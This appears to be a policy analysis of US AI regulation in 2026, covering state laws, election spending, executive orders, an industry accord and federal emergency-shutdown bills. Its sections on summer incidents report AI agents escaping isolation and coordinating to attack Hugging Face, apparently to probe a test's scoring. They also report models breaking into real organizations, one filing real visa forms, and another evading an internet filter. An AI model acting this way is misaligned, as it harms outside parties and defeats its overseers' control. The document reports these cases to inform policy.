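The first was in Colorado. A 2024 statute, SB 24-205, required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or medical care, to take reasonable care against discrimination. It was the only state law the president's order had mentioned by name, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. The department's press statement did not mention the task force, and Commerce had still not published its list of onerous laws, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The department evidently did not need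 the referral that was supposed to come first.

On April 27 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado had jointly asked for the delay because the legislature might soon replace the law. The order was therefore less of a victory for the federal government than it looked. The legislature replaced the law in May with SB 189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and for its first three years gives companies 60 days to correct a violation before the state can act. In *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, McDermott expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law as well. The suit probably added to the pressure on legislators, but they were already drafting a replacement, and Colorado had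 postponed the old law before.

The second case concerned Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which produce realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department filed in support in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge also found no irreparable harm and did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day.

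These two orders are very weak evidence of whether the constitutional arguments will succeed. The arguments are more informative, and National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) describes how xAI made them in Colorado.

The commerce clause gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred from it that a state law may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the law's local benefits justify. xAI argued that Colorado was regulating conduct outside its borders, since its law applied to any system that affected even one resident, wherever the company built or ran it. A company could make the same argument against California's SB 53. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even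 though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Since that decision, a challenger has to show discrimination or a clearly excessive burden, not just that a state law changes how companies behave elsewhere. The frontier laws apply to Californian and out-of-state companies alike.

xAI's First Amendment argument is more promising. It treats a chatbot's answers as expression and says that Colorado was forcing the company to change them to suit the state's view of fairness. It also says that mandatory disclosures compel a company to speak. Frontier laws do not tell a model what to say about anything, so the first half has little bearing on them. The second half could matter. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably gone too far in making social media companies report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. A developer could argue that a published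 safety framework likewise forces it to take a position on a disputed subject. A confidential report of an accident is harder to describe in those terms.

In Colorado, the Justice Department argued instead that the state's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race and sex while exempting efforts to increase diversity. That argument has no obvious application to laws about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

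The order hasn't discouraged California, the largest state, either. Eleven months after President Trump signed it, the state sued OpenAI, and the California Attorney General's Office announced the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). A federal ban on AI-specific statutes might not have stopped the suit, because the suit relies on general business and nuisance law.

### What the industry's money bought

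The 2026 elections test the claim that concentrated industry money decides these disputes. The main pro-industry group was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future (2025) said it wanted a "consistent national regulatory framework", which in practice meant overriding the states. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta had started a separate super PAC aimed partly at state regulation.

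Public First, a network that supports stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, against at least $54 million for Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by the network's main fund. Both sides in this election were therefore organized and had substantial industry funding, but the movement for stricter rules depends on one AI company for much of its money, which is an obvious weakness.

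At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won (85 percent), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59 percent). However, those figures mostly reflect which races each group entered. Leading the Future favored safe seats, and most of its candidates in competitive races lost. In South Carolina, the network and a closely linked group spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, trying to keep the Republican senator Darline Graham in office. She lost to a Democrat in a state that President Trump had carried by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*).

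Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. His defeat is the best evidence of the industry's power, but it is hard to argue that money decided the race, because the side that spent more lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, or 29 percent of its primary spending, which UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts at $27.38 million. Public First spent $15 million to help him, nearly twice as much.

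The victory also cost the campaign future donations. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, and in October Ron Conway, another major donor, said he would not give again.

At least four state legislators who wrote prominent AI bills ran for higher office in 2026. Bores lost, Fiefia won his primary, and Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado won seats in Congress. Four races are too few to establish a pattern, and San Francisco would have elected a Democrat whatever bills Wiener had written. Still, this record gives state legislators little reason to think that writing an AI bill would end their careers.

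Winning candidates do not always side with the groups that backed them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida, who later endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

Voters' views of AI probably limited what the money could achieve. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. But it was also a bad year for Republicans, and much of the anger was about data centers and electricity bills, so the election results are weak evidence of demand for rules on frontier models in particular.

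Money is more useful for blocking a law than for passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made this point after the election when he said that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The same is true of a bill to preempt state AI laws, so the filibuster protects state rules from Congress as well as AI companies from new federal rules. As long as neither side has 60 votes, companies must comply with whatever California, New York and Illinois enact.

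### One rulebook or fifty

The industry has a serious case for a single national standard. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. A company with ten employees cannot hire lawyers to follow all these bills, as a large company can. If every state defines an AI system differently, the small company may have to study fifty statutes to learn which apply to it. CCIA also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035.

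Some rules can also conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave an example at a debate in Washington on December 1, 2026. Some online safety laws require a service to verify its users' ages but restrict it from collecting or storing the personal information it would use to do so. He warned that small firms might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult, which would leave residents with fewer services and reduce competition for large companies.

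This argument works fairly well against a law like Colorado's original one, which applied to businesses that used AI as well as those that built it, and could require yearly impact assessments. The Justice Department said in its complaint that the law would "disproportionately burden small businesses and start-ups" (Prentzel, 2026, *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI in effort to block Colorado AI*). Some of that burden was real, and Colorado's politicians had concluded that the law needed changes.

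The argument that a patchwork of state laws burdens start-ups is weak against the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, because a start-up with ten employees falls far below their thresholds and has no obligations under them. The three laws differ, most visibly in their deadlines for reporting incidents, but a company can meet all three deadlines by meeting the shortest. None of the laws requires a company to get approval, though President Trump said when he signed the order that companies could "forget it" if they needed fifty approvals from fifty states.

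The states' main reply is that Congress has not acted. Fiefia, who took part in the same debate, called the states "laboratories of democracy" and said they give federal lawmakers examples to build on. The FRONTIER Act supports his point, since it has the same compute threshold as California's law and an annual audit like the one in Illinois. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve any direct conflicts. That would give companies most of the uniformity they ask for, but the rules would be stricter.

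Fiefia also made a concession that the industry could use. He would keep state authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but he thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That is sensible, because a cyberattack by an escaped model would not be confined to one state. The case for a national rule is therefore strongest for frontier AI, where the burden of differing state laws is smallest. A federal law that replaced state duties with equal or stronger ones would satisfy this argument. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state duties without replacing them, which a company's wish for a single set of rules does not justify.

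## Presidential action from the 2023 order to the 2026 accord

The federal government has already imposed a binding duty on frontier developers nationwide without a vote in Congress. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they were protecting the model against theft and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

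### An order that lasted fifteen months

Biden based the order on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the 1950 act as a broad set of authorities to influence domestic industry in the interest of national defense. A president can use it, for example, to make a company put government contracts ahead of its other customers. Biden used a more modest power, to collect information about industries that matter to defense. This power allowed the government to make companies report, but not to stop a model.

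Agencies acted quickly on the order at first. It gave Commerce 90 days to start using its powers under the act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) claims that by July 2024 agencies had finished every task due within 270 days on schedule. Commerce did not propose the formal regulation until September 2024, and never completed it. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reported that month that the regulation would also cover anyone who acquired a large computing cluster.

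President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes the plan that followed in July and the accompanying orders on ideologically neutral AI for federal agencies, American AI exports and faster data center construction. Neither the plan nor the orders restored the reporting duty.

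A president can create a duty with a signature, and the next president can remove it the same way. A developer that expects a rule to disappear after the next election has little reason to reorganize its research around it. A completed regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to propose the repeal, take public comments and defend its reasons in court.

Still, the order had effects that outlasted its repeal. California, New York and Illinois adopted its threshold of 10^26 operations, as did the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. The government's program for testing models also began under Biden, and President Trump kept it.

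### Who tests a frontier model

President Trump issued his own order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

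The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance, and does not specify what happens if a test goes badly. Officials would presumably try persuasion or turn to another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models.

The industry seems to have influenced the order. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that President Trump shelved the earlier, broader draft on May 21, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. But the calls may have had less effect than this suggests, since the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22, according to Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.

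Outsiders cannot judge how well the program works because its rules are not public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported on a White House meeting in early August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies about how the government would handle frontier models. Smaller AI companies were understandably unhappy with the secrecy, since they cannot plan for rules they have not seen.

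Apart from the NSA, the main tester is a small center in the Commerce Department, known until this autumn as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the center has a significant concentration of technical expertise.

The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives a less flattering account of the center, which receives $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and a tenth of the $100 million training cost at which California's vetoed SB 1047 would have started to cover a model. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent leader since. It has also stopped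 publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

On these facts, the argument that the government lacks expertise is fairly strong today. But the main cause is a low budget, which Congress could raise. Britain spends eight times as much, though its AI industry is much smaller. A harder problem is that nobody, including the companies, has a standard way to test agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only whether an agent had, for example, booked the right flight, and so could miss a huge mistake along the way. More money would help but might not solve this problem.

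Officials have repeatedly acted within days or weeks when they used orders and requests, but the one formal regulation they attempted was still unfinished after fifteen months. The complaint about speed therefore applies more to detailed rules than to a power to intervene in an emergency.

### The incidents of summer 2026 and the companies' own pauses

Testing before release would probably not have prevented the year's most serious incident, because it happened during OpenAI's own testing. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents had likely carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on July 16.

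METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on August 26. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring program worked.

Anthropic also had failures. On July 30 it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts another case, which Anthropic reported in October. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department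 website and submitted it. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

Both companies stopped some of their work. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

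OpenAI paused work again in September, more broadly than before. On September 20, an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's account of OpenAI's report. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. It promised not to resume until it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

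These pauses weaken the claim that the economy could not bear any halt, at least when the halt lasts weeks and affects one company. They are much weaker evidence that companies will hold back when doing so is expensive. No law required either company to stop, and OpenAI decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, sixteen days after announcing the first pause.

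### What six companies signed

On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it created no new regulatory requirements. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's four commitments.

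1. Each company will monitor the capabilities and behavior of its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. This describes the Hugging Face attack almost exactly, but OpenAI already had safeguards in July, so much depends on whether the new ones are better.

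2. An internal team will check that these controls work and fix any problems. Its members will be employees of the company they are checking.

3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company can therefore choose its own examiner.

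4. An independent committee of the board will oversee this work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish those reports or show them to the government.

The signatories did not set dates until December 3, when they met administration officials. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each board committee "will aim" to meet by January 31 as well. The auditors could be in place a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

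The Accord provides no penalty for signatories that break a commitment. President Trump called it "morally binding", and as of early November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

A broken promise could still cause a company legal trouble indirectly, because state and federal law prohibit companies from deceiving the public. California is already suing OpenAI partly over the company's statements about its safety practices. A company that publicly promised to hire an auditor and never did would give a plaintiff useful evidence. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the Accord's term.

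Complying with the Accord also carries legal risks. The signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The more rival companies coordinate to slow development, the greater their antitrust risk, unless Congress authorizes it.

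### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the period began with the announcement, the deadline is February 1, 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from October 15, when the Force adopted its charter, which would make the deadline February 12.

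At the October 15 meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the Accord. According to the White House, participants did not discuss any new laws or rules. The next day, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents during training, which are also voluntary.

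The Force has been stricter about incidents. After the visa applications came to light, it said that developers must disclose them immediately, and its leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". Michael is designing the reporting system for companies. The Force's statement does not itself create a legal duty, however, so a company that ignored it would be breaking the law only if another law already required it to report.

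In an interview on October 17, Clayton said that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat" and is requiring companies to address any harms. The Force is considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026), although Clayton also said that he did not want to hold developers back. Without a new statute, he would need an existing power to collect the reports. An obvious candidate is the Defense Production Act, which Biden used for the order that President Trump revoked.

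### Do voluntary measures replace law, prepare it or delay it?

The administration's own words are the best evidence that it means its measures to replace law. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and said "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. President Trump asked the Accord's signatories for "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

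People who expect voluntary measures to prepare the way for law have some historical support. Biden obtained voluntary commitments from 15 companies in 2023 and built his order on them within months. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the June order, though voluntary in form, builds "significant institutional architecture", including the classified tests and the review period before release. A later Congress could make that review compulsory without designing it from scratch. The Accord's signatories also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.

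The argument that these measures delay legislation rests mainly on timing. In mid-September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". Two weeks later, the Accord gave reluctant politicians something to cite. The Force's report is due about a month after the present Congress ends, so a hesitant legislator can say that it would be premature to vote before the report appears. Governor Newsom gained a year in much the same way when he vetoed SB 1047 and asked experts to study the question.

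But the Accord cannot have caused much of the delay so far, because Congress had already failed for years to agree on AI rules, and the FRONTIER Act was still in committee three weeks before the Accord was signed.

The Accord has also not satisfied all its signatories. Anthropic has since shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the power would cover only a catastrophe that officials could foresee in the near future, with roughly the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for damage and casualties. The draft also serves Anthropic's own interests. It would override some state laws and bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, a protection that must appeal to a company that had to switch off two models in June. Still, Anthropic is proposing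 a binding restriction on itself, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it signed the Accord to avoid one.

There is fairly good evidence that voluntary measures prepare the way for binding duties, especially incident reporting, which the Force moved from a request towards a possible requirement within two weeks. The evidence is poor for binding restrictions, because no commitment in the Accord obliges a company to hold back a dangerous model. If Congress enacted all four commitments unchanged, the result would be close to the Illinois law, with controls and audits but no power to stop a release.

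## The FRONTIER Act and the votes it would need

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the leading bill in Congress, would give officials the power to stop a model, which the White House Accord does not. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it in January. Democrats will control the new Congress, and the president has promised to veto Democratic bills.

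### What companies would have to do

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives sorts companies into three tiers. Any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to report safety incidents and publish a report on each new model. A "large" developer would also have to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor every year. To count as large, a company must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $10 billion and $5 billion. The federal bill would cover a lab that spends billions of its investors' money but has fairly little revenue, which state laws can miss because they base their heavier duties on revenue alone.

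A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. If the incident put lives at immediate risk, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so the bill, unlike California's SB 53, would very probably have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

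The yearly audit checks only whether a company follows its own plan. A very large developer would also need a licensed outside organization to judge, at least every six months, whether the plan is good enough. The test is whether the safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This comparison is central to the cost thesis, so the complaint that safety laws ignore the benefits of AI does not fairly apply to this one. But there is no agreed method for weighing faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and two competent auditors could easily reach opposite answers.

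An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but could not halt the model.

### How an emergency order would work

Only the Secretary could issue an emergency order. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but could reject the advice.

The process starts with a provisional order. The Secretary can issue one before anyone has prepared a technical assessment, and needs only a preliminary determination that developing, releasing or internally using a model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip that step by explaining in writing that the danger is too close to wait. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts at most 45 days.

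The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. The review would not be independent, because the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, would judge the Secretary's own order. The hearing still gives the company some protection, because the department has to hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

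To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must then issue a final order, with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. If the department has published methods for measuring the risk, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. The Secretary must lift the order once the company meets the stated conditions or the risk has passed.

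Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order is issued, except on constitutional claims. The company can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal that court's decision. The judge can overturn the order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, courts check whether an official considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, and do not decide the matter afresh.

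The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days in June. A provisional order of the same length would have ended before any judge could look at the facts. Anthropic's draft bill would make officials persuade a judge first, which protects a company better against a mistaken order but delays the response if the danger is real.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $900 million for one violation lasting the full 90 days of a final order. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years, which might worry executives more than the fine. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not escape the order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

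The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A judge might well insist on a reading closer to the ordinary meaning. If not, a Secretary who wanted to stop a model for a long time would have more freedom to do so than the term "emergency order" suggests.

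The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from limiting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. They could still use export controls for a different reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign government, so the clause might mainly change the reasons they give for restricting models.

This is a strong, binding restriction, but it is far from a general pause. Each order applies to one developer, so stopping the whole industry would take a separate order, with its own evidence, for every company. The Secretary of Commerce works for the president, so the power will probably go unused if the president does not want to slow AI down.

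### From a three-year bar to a federal floor

Obernolte and Trahan's bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they released on June 4, but the bill and the draft treat the states quite differently.

The June draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as Hendrix explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. States could still have regulated how people use AI. In return, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans, undergo audits every six months and report incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

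Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while unions and consumer advocates attacked its treatment of the states. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

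The July bill contained only the safety rules. Most of the rest went into eleven other bills, which cleared the House Science Committee that month but had not reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act narrowed preemption to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but gave it no expiry date. Bullock now called the act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, though he still wanted some flaws fixed. His change of view suggests that critics like him objected mainly to the preemption rather than the federal rules.

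In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). But on November 19, after the elections, Trahan published an outline of a different version. Her version uses floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

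His hesitation is understandable. Under a federal floor, a company would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, so a legislator who joined the bill to get one national standard would have little reason to keep supporting it. Even Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, praised the July bill in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office for offering uniform rules "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". But many Democrats want the states to keep their powers. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. Trahan's choice makes sense in the House, where Democrats will not need Republican votes, but it could lose the Republican support they will need in the Senate.

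With a federal floor, somebody also has to decide which law is stricter, a problem that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. The federal deadline of 72 hours is stricter than California's usual 15 days. But a company with $600 million in annual revenue and $500 million in AI spending would fall under California's heavier duties and not the federal bill's. If judges compare the laws clause by clause, companies will have to follow a mixture of both, and if they compare them as a whole, nobody will know which is stricter until a court rules.

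### The kill-switch bills

Several legislators have proposed a kill switch, a simpler measure like the shutdown capability in California's vetoed SB 1047. Members of both parties in Congress now support the idea.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main provision | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Reps. Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Companies must be able to shut their systems down; the Homeland Security Department can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In a House committee |
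| AI Emergency Button Act | Sen. John Kennedy (R) | Developers must install a way for people to shut a system down | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline | Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) | An outline, not yet legal text | Released in November |

Lieu's bill is the most developed of these. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, twice the FRONTIER Act's figure.

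Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). OpenAI's agents escaped from a structured test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. The FRONTIER Act is better on this point because it covers internal use.

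Bill Gates has dismissed the whole debate as a sign of "how nontechnical various people are". He told NBC News that AI systems do not yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that he would prefer mandatory monitoring. His claim about AI systems looks doubtful after the Hugging Face attack, but his case for monitoring is stronger. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to conclude that its own agents were responsible, and a company that does not know its agents are attacking will not know to use a shutdown switch.

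Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, introduced in September, goes much further than any of these.

### The arithmetic of the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. According to the latest counts from Lau and colleagues, by December 1 they had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three still undecided, and they will have 56 senators to the Republicans' 44. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, will then largely control which bills reach the House floor. If every member votes, a bill needs 218 votes to pass the House, so it could pass without Republican votes even if 41 Democrats opposed it.

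In the Senate, 56 Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Kennedy has written his own kill-switch bill. According to Crowell & Moring, Josh Hawley of Missouri has sponsored a bill with a Democrat, Chris Murphy, that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. Counting both, Democrats would need two more Republicans. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and wants a much slower pace of development, thinks that 60 votes are "actually probably possible" for an AI bill. That seems right for incident reports and audits. It is less clear for letting the Commerce Department halt a model, since a senator can worry about rogue agents and still not trust the department with a company's main product.

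Democrats could also abolish the filibuster by a simple majority vote, but they would gain little while the president can veto whatever they pass.

With everyone present, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives (28 if Democrats win all three open seats). That is a quarter of Senate Republicans but at most about 18 percent of House Republicans, so the Senate is the harder chamber. These figures assume that no Democrat defects. If five Democratic senators voted no, an override would need 16 Republican senators, more than a third of those in the chamber.

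At least six House Republicans put their names to bills, drafts or outlines on AI safety in 2026: Obernolte, Moran, Maloy, Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin and Mike Lawler. Far more members vote for a typical bill than sponsor it, so reaching 31 is conceivable even if some of the six have left. But members find it much easier to vote for a bill than to override their own party's president, who can support a rival in their next primary. Wiblin expects a two-thirds majority for strong rules only after another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack.

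There is some evidence that AI-related legislation can win large majorities. On November 9 the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25, more than two thirds, to advance a measure that deals partly with data centers' effect on electricity bills. But cheaper electricity is much easier to support than a limit on frontier models.

### "Mr. Veto"

Before the elections, President Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" and refuse to approve Democratic-led legislation if Republicans lost their majority. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) suggests that he may have to reconsider on AI because it is one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

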